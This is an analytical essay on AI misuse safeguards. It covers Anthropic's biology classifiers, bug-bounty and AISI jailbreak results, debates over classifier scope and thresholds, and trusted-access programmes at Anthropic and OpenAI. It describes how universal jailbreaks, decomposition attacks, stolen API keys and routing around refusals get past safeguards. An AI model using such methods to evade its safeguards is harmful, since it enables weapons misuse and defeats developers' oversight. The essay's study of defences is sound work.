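| Classifier system | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
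|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty programme, but outside experts found some |
| Two-stage system with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last of these systems, and the single vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The large apparent improvement over the first system is based on a small number of vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If finds are independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payment rules also changed between some of the tests. A bounty programme also doesn't attract every capable attacker, as outside experts showed when they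 beat the third system with substantial effort and automated tools.

These tests did not include attacks on a model without classifiers, so they can't show how much effort a classifier adds. AISI's tests of the biological safeguards on two leading systems released six months apart are more useful. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

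The second system needed about 40 times as much effort, but classifiers may not explain the whole increase. AISI attributes the general progress in biology to several changes, including real-time monitoring, better refusal training and faster repair of known jailbreaks. AISI also made a comparison within one model, which removes some of these differences, and found that jailbreaks for biological misuse took much longer to find than jailbreaks for other misuse. Davies (2025) gave figures of five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work.

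This looks like the effect of classifiers that cover only biology. The comparison is imperfect because developers may also put more refusal training into biology, and AISI notes that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend, but a difference of around 30 times is hard to dismiss. For a model or subject without a classifier, 10 minutes of expert time seems a better guess than several hours, and an attacker who finds a working jailbreak online may need no expertise.

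AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, with or without safeguards. A classifier makes attacks take more effort, which may be enough to stop most novices, but the effort required may be falling. Anthropic's automated attack system took only 24 to 48 hours to match results that had taken the bounty programme weeks to months. If attackers acquire similar tools, hours of human effort will become a poor measure of protection.

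### How good are the answers after a jailbreak?

A classifier can also help when a jailbreak gets past it, because the attacker may have had to disguise the request so heavily that the model reasons badly about it. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with two attacks that had worked against older classifiers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance and the second removed about half.

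Successful jailbreaks in the public challenge also lost detail. Over the eight questions, they earned on average about 69% of the points for detail that an unguarded model earned. The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

AISI's findings are less reassuring. It says its universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. These findings are compatible if crude attacks make answers worse and skilled ones do not, but then the loss of quality protects least against the most capable attackers. The results are also hard to compare because there is no agreed way to grade a jailbreak's severity, as Anthropic acknowledged when it proposed its own framework. AISI looks for answers about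 as accurate as those from a model without safeguards, while Anthropic's main tests accept answers with half as much detail.

Without a classifier, attackers can choose simpler jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact. They therefore save time and may also get better advice.

### Thirty days of help

Under the sustained-help assumption, a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so Anthropic can tolerate some successful jailbreaks. If a jailbreak works for two days before the company fixes it, a novice gets two days of advice on a project that takes months.

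In 2025, the company estimated that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on one day in every 5 to 10, or less often. If an attacker needs d days of help and can get it on a fraction f of days, collecting it takes about d ÷ f calendar days.

Suppose the attacker needs 30 days of help. With a classifier, f is at most 0.1 to 0.2, so collecting that help takes at least 150 to 300 days. Without a classifier, if some public jailbreak always defeats the refusal training, f is 1 and it takes 30 days. The 30-day figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows how much help a real attacker would need. The example suggests that a classifier could turn a month of advice into five to ten months of waiting and retrying, with more chances for the attacker to make a mistake, lose interest or get caught.

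The calculated delay depends on how the attacker can use the help. Laboratory work might take six months anyway. If a jailbreak were available one day in five, there would be 36 open days in that time, and an attacker who could save up questions for them would get all 30 days of help without any delay. At one day in ten, there would be only 18 open days, which is too few. The classifier causes the most delay when each step depends on an answer the attacker needs immediately.

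It also matters whether the open days are consecutive. One day in ten over a year could mean 36 scattered days or a single stretch of about five weeks, which would cover the whole 30 days. A stretch that long is realistic. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often make simple repairs within 1 to 10 days but that deeper flaws might take weeks or months. In February 2026, it admitted that repairs to the jailbreaks it had found privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

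Public jailbreaks seem to have been rarer so far than estimated. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its ASL-3 classifiers. Its contractors also searched criminal forums and markets and found none, though Anthropic concedes they may not have gotten into the right ones. On this evidence, f is close to zero for an attacker who relies on public jailbreaks.

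This estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who can make a private jailbreak. Successful participants in the public challenge needed 50 hours on average, and after similar effort such an attacker might have access until Anthropic noticed. But only about 1% of those who had beaten the first question succeeded. Much of a classifier's protection may come from how few people both intend to build a weapon and have a talent for jailbreaking. An attacker could buy a jailbreak instead, but would risk exposure, and Anthropic thinks sellers are unlikely to find enough customers without the company hearing about it. None of these obstacles applies when refusal training is the only barrier and a jailbreak is easy to find online.

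### When one answer is enough

The argument about waiting fails if the attacker needs very little help. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that sustained help probably raises risk more than a single exchange, but he thinks a single exchange could still provide substantial uplift. An attacker may have only one or a few bottlenecks left, and an answer that removes the last one could determine whether the weapons project succeeds.

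Mowshowitz's objection seems strongest for people who already have most of the skills they need, while Anthropic's assumption is more plausible for the novices it had in mind. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. A novice with a 50% chance at each step has about a 0.1% chance overall, and an answer that guarantees one step only doubles it. Someone with a 90% chance at nine steps and a 5% chance at the tenth has about a 2% chance overall. If one answer raises the tenth step to 90% as well, the overall chance becomes 35%, an 18-fold increase.

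If one open day is enough, the delay from a classifier shrinks to perhaps 5 to 10 days at the rates Anthropic estimated, which would barely hinder a year-long project. The classifier would still be valuable if public jailbreaks stay as rare as they have been, but an occasional lapse would no longer be minor.

Experiments with novices give each side some support. In AISI's studies, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with an internet-only group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Someone could save such a protocol and use it later without the model, which is the kind of case that worries Mowshowitz. But AISI also found that novices who interacted more with a model during laboratory work were more likely to succeed. That fits Anthropic's view, although more persistent participants may have both asked more and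 worked harder, and Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells.

Anthropic concedes that it is uncertain how much risk short interactions pose, but it has still treated brevity as reassuring. The Next Web reports that the company thought a lapse on its contractor platform was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason is weaker if a few answers can be enough to help someone cause harm.

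If the assumption is wrong, Anthropic still expects its classifiers to reduce risk meaningfully, though it is less confident of this. They are meant to block brief requests as well as long projects, and many of the jailbreaks that get past them seem to degrade the answers. Without a classifier, both of these protections are lost, and only refusal training remains against a person who needs a single answer.

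## Why is a classifier's scope kept narrow?

Developers aim classifiers at only a few subjects, even though classifiers can stop a single dangerous answer as well as a long project. The main reason is that honest people ask most of the questions in any subject, even a dangerous one. A wider scope interrupts more of their work, and a more accurate classifier only partly solves this problem.

### What a wider scope costs

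Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle to widening a classifier's scope. The 2025 classifiers added nearly a quarter to the computing power needed to run the model, but a year later Cunningham and colleagues reported that their final system needed about 40 times less than their exchange classifier did on its own. Much of the saving comes from sending only doubtful exchanges to the second stage, which uses more computing power, so a wider scope would reduce the saving by making more exchanges look doubtful. For example, if the share of traffic sent to the second stage rose from a tenth to a half, that stage would need five times as much computing power.

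Classifiers add little delay to each answer, but they take time to develop. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work to train one classifier to recognize harmless biology questions. A crude classifier that blocks nearly a whole subject is quicker to build, so a developer in a hurry may start with a scope that is too wide.

False alarms also fell from 44% of traffic for the early prototype to at most 0.05% for the 2026 system. But the newer system covered a narrow subject, so we shouldn't expect a rate that low from a classifier that covers all of virology.

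Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. If the scope includes virology and the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question about a virus, it is working as designed, so making it more accurate would not help the researcher. Anthropic gives two examples of how closely dangerous and useful work can overlap. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

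We can write the choice as a rough inequality. For some category of requests, let π be the share that comes from attackers, h the expected harm from answering an attacker, and b the benefit of answering an honest user. Blocking the category is worthwhile if

πh > (1 − π)b.

Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and each honest user gets $10 of value from an answer. Blocking all of these requests is then worthwhile only if answering the attacker would add at least about $1 million in expected harm. Developers have to judge whether an answer would add that much, for example by raising the chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion by one in a million.

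For the production steps of a known weapon, total b is small because few honest users need the answers. For virology in general, it is large. A more capable model increases both h and b, so greater capability doesn't necessarily justify a wider scope.

The balance also differs between threats, so a model can have a classifier for one and none for another. Claude Opus 4.6 had classifiers for biological weapons but no blocking safeguards against cyberattacks, as Anthropic noted when it compared the model with Fable 5. Security professionals need help with many of the same tasks as attackers, and they can also use AI to defend themselves. In biology, however, Anthropic found it hard to imagine AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing AI-assisted risks.

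Developers sometimes add a subject to a classifier's scope after seeing misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes people who used Claude to write software for rockets, drones and other conventional weapons. Anthropic says it recently launched classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development.

### Why novel weapons had no classifier in February 2026

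The classifiers for known weapons were meant to stop novices. For novel weapons, Anthropic worried mainly about moderately well-funded programmes with their own experts. International agreements prohibit such programmes, but Anthropic cites credible evidence that some operate in secret. A sufficiently capable model could help them much as a team of world-class specialists would, by suggesting hypotheses and improving designs. Anthropic considered each step towards an attack plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. However, the damage could far exceed that of any past pandemic.

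Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to every use that might matter here. It judged Opus 4.6 too weak to give such programmes substantial help, and it worried that blocking every relevant use would slow beneficial life sciences research. In terms of the inequality, h was still small and b was large.

The evidence that the model was too weak was mixed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. It passed the lower threshold on all six computational tasks involving pathogens and the upper threshold on three. However, when PhD-level experts used a model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus, their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic considered 1.8 or more enough to rule out the dangerous capability.

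Experts who spent two days discussing weapons ideas with the model found that it made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce original insights. They also noticed invented citations and poor judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing. Anthropic's case therefore depended more on what experts could do with the model than on its test scores, several of which were above human level. The company admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to weapons programmes.

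Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons, which had no dedicated classifier, as "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". Leaving the higher risk without a classifier may still be reasonable, because the right scope also depends on the downsides of blocking. Anthropic wasn't sure that any way of making that risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society as a whole.

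That concern would remain however capable the models became. The claim that they were too weak could expire with the next release.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, now called CB-2, originally covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors create and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. The company changed it on May 26, 2026. The new version covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, The Next Web reported. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party record of policy changes, describes this as substituting for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish.

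According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described the change as a revision "to better track the threat model of concern".

The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a state programme has its own specialists and would need six years to design a weapon. A model that cut that to three years would help significantly, but it would not replace any of the specialists. The experts who tested Opus 4.6 had described roughly this kind of help, a gain in the speed and breadth of research.

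Anthropic argues for the new wording on the grounds that rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If that is right, the new threshold measures what matters most, and a model that speeds up routine work is much less worrying. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A programme might have enough experts but lack time, staff for routine analysis, or the ability to work on many ideas at once. A model could then remove that bottleneck without coming close to CB-2.

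The wording mattered more because Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about two weeks after the change. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. In the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

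Under the old wording, this would have come close to admitting that the model had crossed the threshold. But the old version also required that the help lead to weapons far worse than those of the past, so a reader can't tell from "significant uplift" alone whether the model had crossed it.

Crossing CB-2 would have raised the standard of protection. In February, Anthropic recommended that a developer past this threshold make a strong argument that its model would not make such catastrophes significantly more likely. Even well-resourced teams should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or misuse stolen weights. Ordinary classifiers might deter novices without meeting that standard.

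Anthropic widened Fable 5's biology classifier even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, uses this example to argue that developers make many real decisions before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. It proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Such a level could cover the programme that saves three years.

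Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to capture. Fable 5 fits that prediction. He still wants a much higher bar for loosening rules, especially when a decision is pending, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to loosen them. His concern seems justified even though the company added protection in this case, because if the classifier's scope depends on the company's judgement instead of the threshold, the company can narrow it again without breaking any rule.

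In September, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was also below CB-2, again with some uncertainty. Fable 5.1 kept the biological safeguards of Fable 5. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

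The reviewers also question a test in which Mythos 5.1 had to design RNA sequences. The model could use up to one million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the humans' resources were worth 2 to 10 times as much. Since models often do better on hard problems when they can use more tokens, the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 could do.

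### Fable 5 launches with almost all biology blocked

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into competing models. If a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the system told the user. This happened for most biology and chemistry requests.

Anthropic was no longer certain that a narrow classifier for known biological weapons was enough. Well-resourced attackers might want help with highly risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In August, the company also cited the 2026 threat assessment by the US intelligence agencies, who consider it likely that several states have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

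As evidence of the models' new abilities, Anthropic published a test with adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic modification would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They could not have memorised the results, because the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had developed the candidate viruses and their properties were unpublished. Anthropic's strongest models beat specialised protein models without being trained for this task.

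The test supports the claim that the models can do useful work in virus design. It is weaker evidence that they are dangerous, because shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting and the viruses were meant for therapy. The test also did not measure how well the classifier works. The launch announcement did report tests of how well classifiers work, but for cyberattacks. Outside participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

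The classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all subjects, so the share for biology alone must be smaller. But the average doesn't show how unevenly users were affected. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier fired in all of them, the overall rate would be only 2%, but a biologist would hardly be able to use the model for work.

Many of the blocked questions were elementary. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, cites questions about what causes hay fever and how asthma medicine works. Opus 4.8 typically answered such questions accurately. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

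With a good model to fall back on, users lose little when a broad classifier blocks elementary questions. Honest users lose the most in advanced research, where the stronger model is most useful and also most dangerous. This may explain why Anthropic accepted such a broad classifier in June after worrying in February about the effect one would have on beneficial research. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards.

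### The classifier gets narrower

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier for Fable 5. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Patients should now be able to ask Fable 5 about their lab results, and doctors should get more help with clinical tasks.

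Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes) still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. These include requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and plans to give researchers access through separate programmes.

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85% of the old fallbacks in those tests were on questions Anthropic now considers safe to answer. That would be a large improvement for ordinary users.

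The 85% reduction in alarms is good evidence that the new classifier is more convenient, but almost no evidence that it still catches everything it should, because ignoring 85% of the old alarms at random would produce the same reduction. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't say how many harmful requests it misses. To judge the trade-off, an outsider would need to know how often each version misses dangerous requests, including disguised ones.

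### Dual-use research by expert users

Anthropic's September threat report describes people whom the narrower classifiers did not target. In five cases, scientists used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. They used VPNs, resellers or other means to reach Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it.

| Research | Claude model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
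| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Not named | Classifiers blocked the requests for help with a grant application, but Claude later helped to edit research documents |
| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Claude helped over several weeks on models without these classifiers |
| Immune evasion by orthopoxviruses, a group that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | Claude drafted a whole grant application |
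| Cataloguing and optimising toxins from animal venoms | Not named | Work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Not named | Work went ahead largely unimpeded |

The avian influenza case is relevant to the decision to leave weaker models without classifiers. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and Anthropic believes that its classifiers pushed the work onto its weakest models. It estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design, much less than a stronger model would have. That fits the argument that they were too weak to need classifiers, but the estimate is Anthropic's own, and "clerical" seems to understate help with designing experiments on a potential pandemic virus.

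In the orthopoxvirus case, Opus 5, a recent and capable model, wrote the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan in about an hour. The classifiers allowed the project because it was meant to weaken the virus. But knowledge of the genes involved could also help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity.

Opus 5 also answers the requests that Fable 5's classifier flags. If the same customer had asked Fable 5 in August, the classifier would probably have passed the request to Opus 5, which might have written the same application.

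The venom and toxin cases are the clearest examples of a gap in scope. Anthropic says the classifier allowed this work by design because it was meant to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. These users were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. A more accurate version of the same classifier would presumably have allowed their work too.

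### Did the researchers intend harm?

Anthropic does not claim that they did. It describes them as working scientists and withholds the names of their institutions and countries, partly to protect them. That is a good reason, but without those names outsiders cannot check Anthropic's interpretation.

Some of the behaviour looks suspicious. The researcher on the national toxin programme told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The platform behind the chikungunya application served dozens of life scientists, some with military connections. Its developers built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days.

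Much of this could be innocent. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to evade its controls to use Claude even for harmless work. Researchers may keep details vague to protect unpublished results or follow their funder's secrecy rules. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, so the bans don't show that it had established biological misuse.

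Asking about the individual's intentions may also be the wrong test, because an honest researcher could contribute to a weapon without knowing it. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The possibility of unwitting involvement makes the cases more worrying, but it also makes almost any advanced biology at a state institution look potentially dangerous.

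We can infer little from these cases about how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It is also unclear how much difference Claude made, since nobody knows how quickly these experts would have worked without it. Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

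The cases are good evidence that experts doing dual-use work want access to leading models and will go to some trouble to get it. In February, this was largely an assumption in Anthropic's threat model. The cases also make it harder to believe that a narrow classifier aimed at novices is enough once models can help experts.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intentions in highly technical work, and so cannot allow all the beneficial research while stopping all the harmful research. The company now thinks that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who worries more generally that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.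 Trusted-user programmes would not remove that problem, because the company would still decide whom to trust. Checking scientific credentials would not have been enough in these five cases either, because the users were scientists.

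## Who may use a capable model with the classifiers off?

A vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon may ask the same question, in the same words, about how a virus escapes the immune system. If the developer can't tell them apart from the text, it can check each user's employer and project. A user who passes this check is less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous user who asks the same question, so it may be reasonable to switch the classifier off for that user and leave it on for everyone else.

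The inequality for a classifier's scope shows how much vetting could help. In the earlier example, blocking made sense only if answering an attacker would add more than about $1 million in expected harm. Suppose a vetting process admits half of the honest users but only one attacker in a hundred. The ratio of attackers to honest users falls by a factor of 50, so blocking the people who passed makes sense only if that harm exceeds about $50 million. The gain is smaller if the attackers who get through are the most capable ones, which seems likely because they had to be professional biologists or pass as them.

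### Checking the user as well as the text

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) turns this idea into a design. The paper's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Refusing such questions frustrates honest users, but answering them leaves the developer open to a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a forbidden request into a series of ordinary-looking ones. Better defences against jailbreaks don't solve this, because none of the separate questions breaks a rule. Existing safeguards consider who seems to be asking, but they get that information from the conversation, where anyone can claim to be a virologist.

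Under the proposal, experts divide a subject into categories by risk and attach a check to each category. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge might be open to everyone, while gene-editing protocols might require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. As the model answers, a classifier works out which category the answer belongs to, and the system looks up whether the user has the right credential. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and name the check that would unlock the answer. In doubtful cases, it can answer but keep fuller logs. Wybitul says a commercial identity check costs under $2 per user and expects it to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a record for investigators.

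The proposal still needs a classifier, which now decides when to ask for credentials. An attacker who disguises a virology question well enough to fool the classifier is never asked for them. To address this, Wybitul suggests storing each sensitive subject in its own module of the model, so that disguising a question would also keep the model from using that knowledge to answer it. This part of the proposal is purely theoretical.

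Wybitul argues that access controls are a strict improvement for requests that a developer already refuses, since users can either accept the refusal as before or get verified. This is true for users, but it is slightly too strong as a claim about safety, because even a demanding check will let in a few attackers whom refusing everyone would keep out.

The trade-off is harder for questions that models now answer freely, since honest users would have to prove who they are to keep getting answers. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the burden on biologists would be much heavier than that average suggests, as with Fable 5's classifiers.

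### Stolen keys, insiders and vetting mistakes

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Business customers usually reach a model with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Anthropic therefore pays outside firms to search criminal forums and markets for leaked keys, especially keys from organisations with exemptions. These searches can find a key that a thief sells or posts, but if the thief keeps it for a private weapons project, the developer would have to notice that the customer's usage had changed.

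Technical controls can make theft harder. OpenAI requires individuals in its cyber programme to set up two secure ways of signing in, at least one of them a physical security key whose secret cannot be copied to another device. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, OpenAI accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a copied API key should not work from the thief's own network. An attacker who has broken into the customer's systems could still send requests from there.

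Insiders are a more basic problem because their credentials are real. A biosafety certificate shows that someone can handle a dangerous pathogen without an accident, but it is weak evidence of whether they would release one on purpose or whether their institute's work might end up in a weapon. The scientists in Anthropic's September threat report would have passed most tests of expertise.

These cases also show how little an ordinary account reveals about its user. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one researcher reached Claude from an unsupported region through US-based virtual infrastructure, using an automatically generated account. A developer would have been harder to fool if it had contacted the person's institution instead of checking where the connection came from. But a state institution that approved of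 the work might well have vouched for its researcher.

Vetting can also fail because of a technical fault. OpenAI found one in the verification process for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its cyber programme, and removed the affected individual accounts. It apologised and invited their owners to apply again under the current rules. Nothing in OpenAI's notice suggests that anyone had misused the access. Unlike a human reviewer's mistake, which typically lets in one wrong applicant, a fault in automated checks can let in many before anybody notices.

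### Anthropic's exemptions in February 2026

When Opus 4 launched, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users, provided that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". Suitable controls included vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and an incident response plan. Anthropic vetted applicants by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. Users also needed a legitimate business reason.

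By February 2026, one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, though the number of people using the models this way may have been much lower. A few hundred users elsewhere also had exemptions.

Claude Gov is a version of Anthropic's models for US government work on the Secret and Top Secret networks of Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic was willing to serve as many authorised people as its computing capacity allowed, without requiring classifiers, and noted that millions of people hold the relevant clearances. Users need a clearance, which involves continuing checks, and must connect from approved locations to an isolated network, so a stolen password would be almost useless to an outsider.

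The remaining danger is that an insider with a security clearance will misuse the model. A clearance is a serious test of whether the government can trust someone with secrets, but it doesn't establish that the person needs help with virology. The government's own monitoring presumably covers much of what Anthropic's would cover elsewhere.

Anthropic tightened the rules for other customers in November 2025. Until then, a large organisation's exemption covered everyone in it. Anthropic still reviews security for the whole organisation, but it now grants access only to employees who demonstrably need it, so a key stolen from the marketing department, for example, should no longer give access to a model with the classifiers off.

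In the same month, Anthropic began to assess whether an organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. This assessment is needed because a well-run state laboratory that studies how to make toxins more potent could pass every test of legitimacy and information security, even though its research would be the reason to refuse it access. Anthropic withheld some details of these criteria for public safety, which makes the criteria harder to game but also prevents outsiders from judging how strict they are.

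### "Unlikely, though not implausible"

Anthropic considered two ways an attacker might exploit an exemption, by winning approval as a trusted customer or by abusing another customer's access, for example with a stolen key. In May 2025, it called this unlikely because it monitored how trusted customers used the models, looked for leaked keys and set security requirements. In February 2026, it gave the same reasons but called it "unlikely, though not implausible". It also expected to grant more exemptions and said its process would have to keep improving.

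A vetting process that is good enough for a few hundred exempt users may not be good enough for 10,000, because small risks add up. Suppose each exempt user has an independent one in 100,000 chance per year of being the route through which an attacker gets serious help with a weapon. With 300 users, the chance that this happens at least once is about 0.3% a year. With 10,000, it is nearly 10%. With a million cleared government users, it is almost certain, so opening Claude Gov to everyone eligible is reasonable only if the clearances and isolated networks make the rate per person far lower. The one in 100,000 rate is invented, and most people who steal keys probably want free computing rather than help with a weapon.

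A failure would also have worse consequences than most jailbreaks. Someone with a working exemption doesn't need to wait for a new jailbreak when an old one stops working, or disguise questions in ways that make the answers worse. They can use the model's full abilities until somebody notices, except when the model refuses because of its training.

Noticing misuse is therefore essential, and Anthropic's argument is weak on this point. Anthropic relied on monitoring trusted customers even though it had de-emphasised offline monitoring for biological misuse. It may monitor exempt customers with a separate, better system, since a few thousand known users are easier to follow than the general public. But professional biologists will ask many alarming questions for good reasons, so misuse may be hard to spot. I expect individual exemptions to help, because reviewers can compare a person's questions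 with the job that justified the exemption.

### From Project Glasswing to verification programmes

Anthropic gave access to its strongest cyber models in a different order, starting with a few selected partners. It decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of the "large increase in capabilities" described in the model's system card. In April 2026, it instead offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work through *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). By June, the project had roughly 200 partners, who had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical software flaws, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026).

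Those flaws show both the benefit and the danger of this access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes checking, disclosing and fixing flaws as the new bottleneck in security. Until a flaw is fixed, a stolen Glasswing account could help an attacker find and exploit it.

When Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview in June, Glasswing partners got the model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards left on. Splitting the permissions by profession limits the damage any one wrongly admitted user can do, since a security engineer doesn't need unrestricted help with virology.

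Access has since become more systematic. In October 2026, Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier. The program offers "reduced blocking classifiers", so some blocking may remain. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists a more permissive set of safeguards, a more cautious description than the June plan to remove the biology safeguards altogether.

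### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began with a wider group of users and more limited permissions. In February 2026, it launched *Trusted Access for Cyber* alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Individuals whose legitimate work triggered these safeguards could verify their identity, while teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

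At first, the safeguards could send a whole account's requests to another model. Owners of flagged accounts could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining trusted access. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases, since joining trusted access would not suit everyone.

In April, OpenAI added more tiers and gave the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for additional security skills. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* illustrates trusted access with a request to demonstrate an attack on a publicly known software flaw. The default GPT-5.5 flagged the chat or declined and offered defensive tools. With trusted access, it built a vulnerable test server and a working demonstration. Defenders can use such a demonstration to check whether a repair works, but attackers could adapt it for use against unrepaired systems.

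The programme is now called Daybreak and has a lower tier, Blue, and a higher tier, Red. The current arrangements are as follows, according to OpenAI and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its latest Mythos model.

| Programme | Who can get in | What it relaxes | Records of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security teams | Cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | 30 days by default for Mythos, with exceptions |
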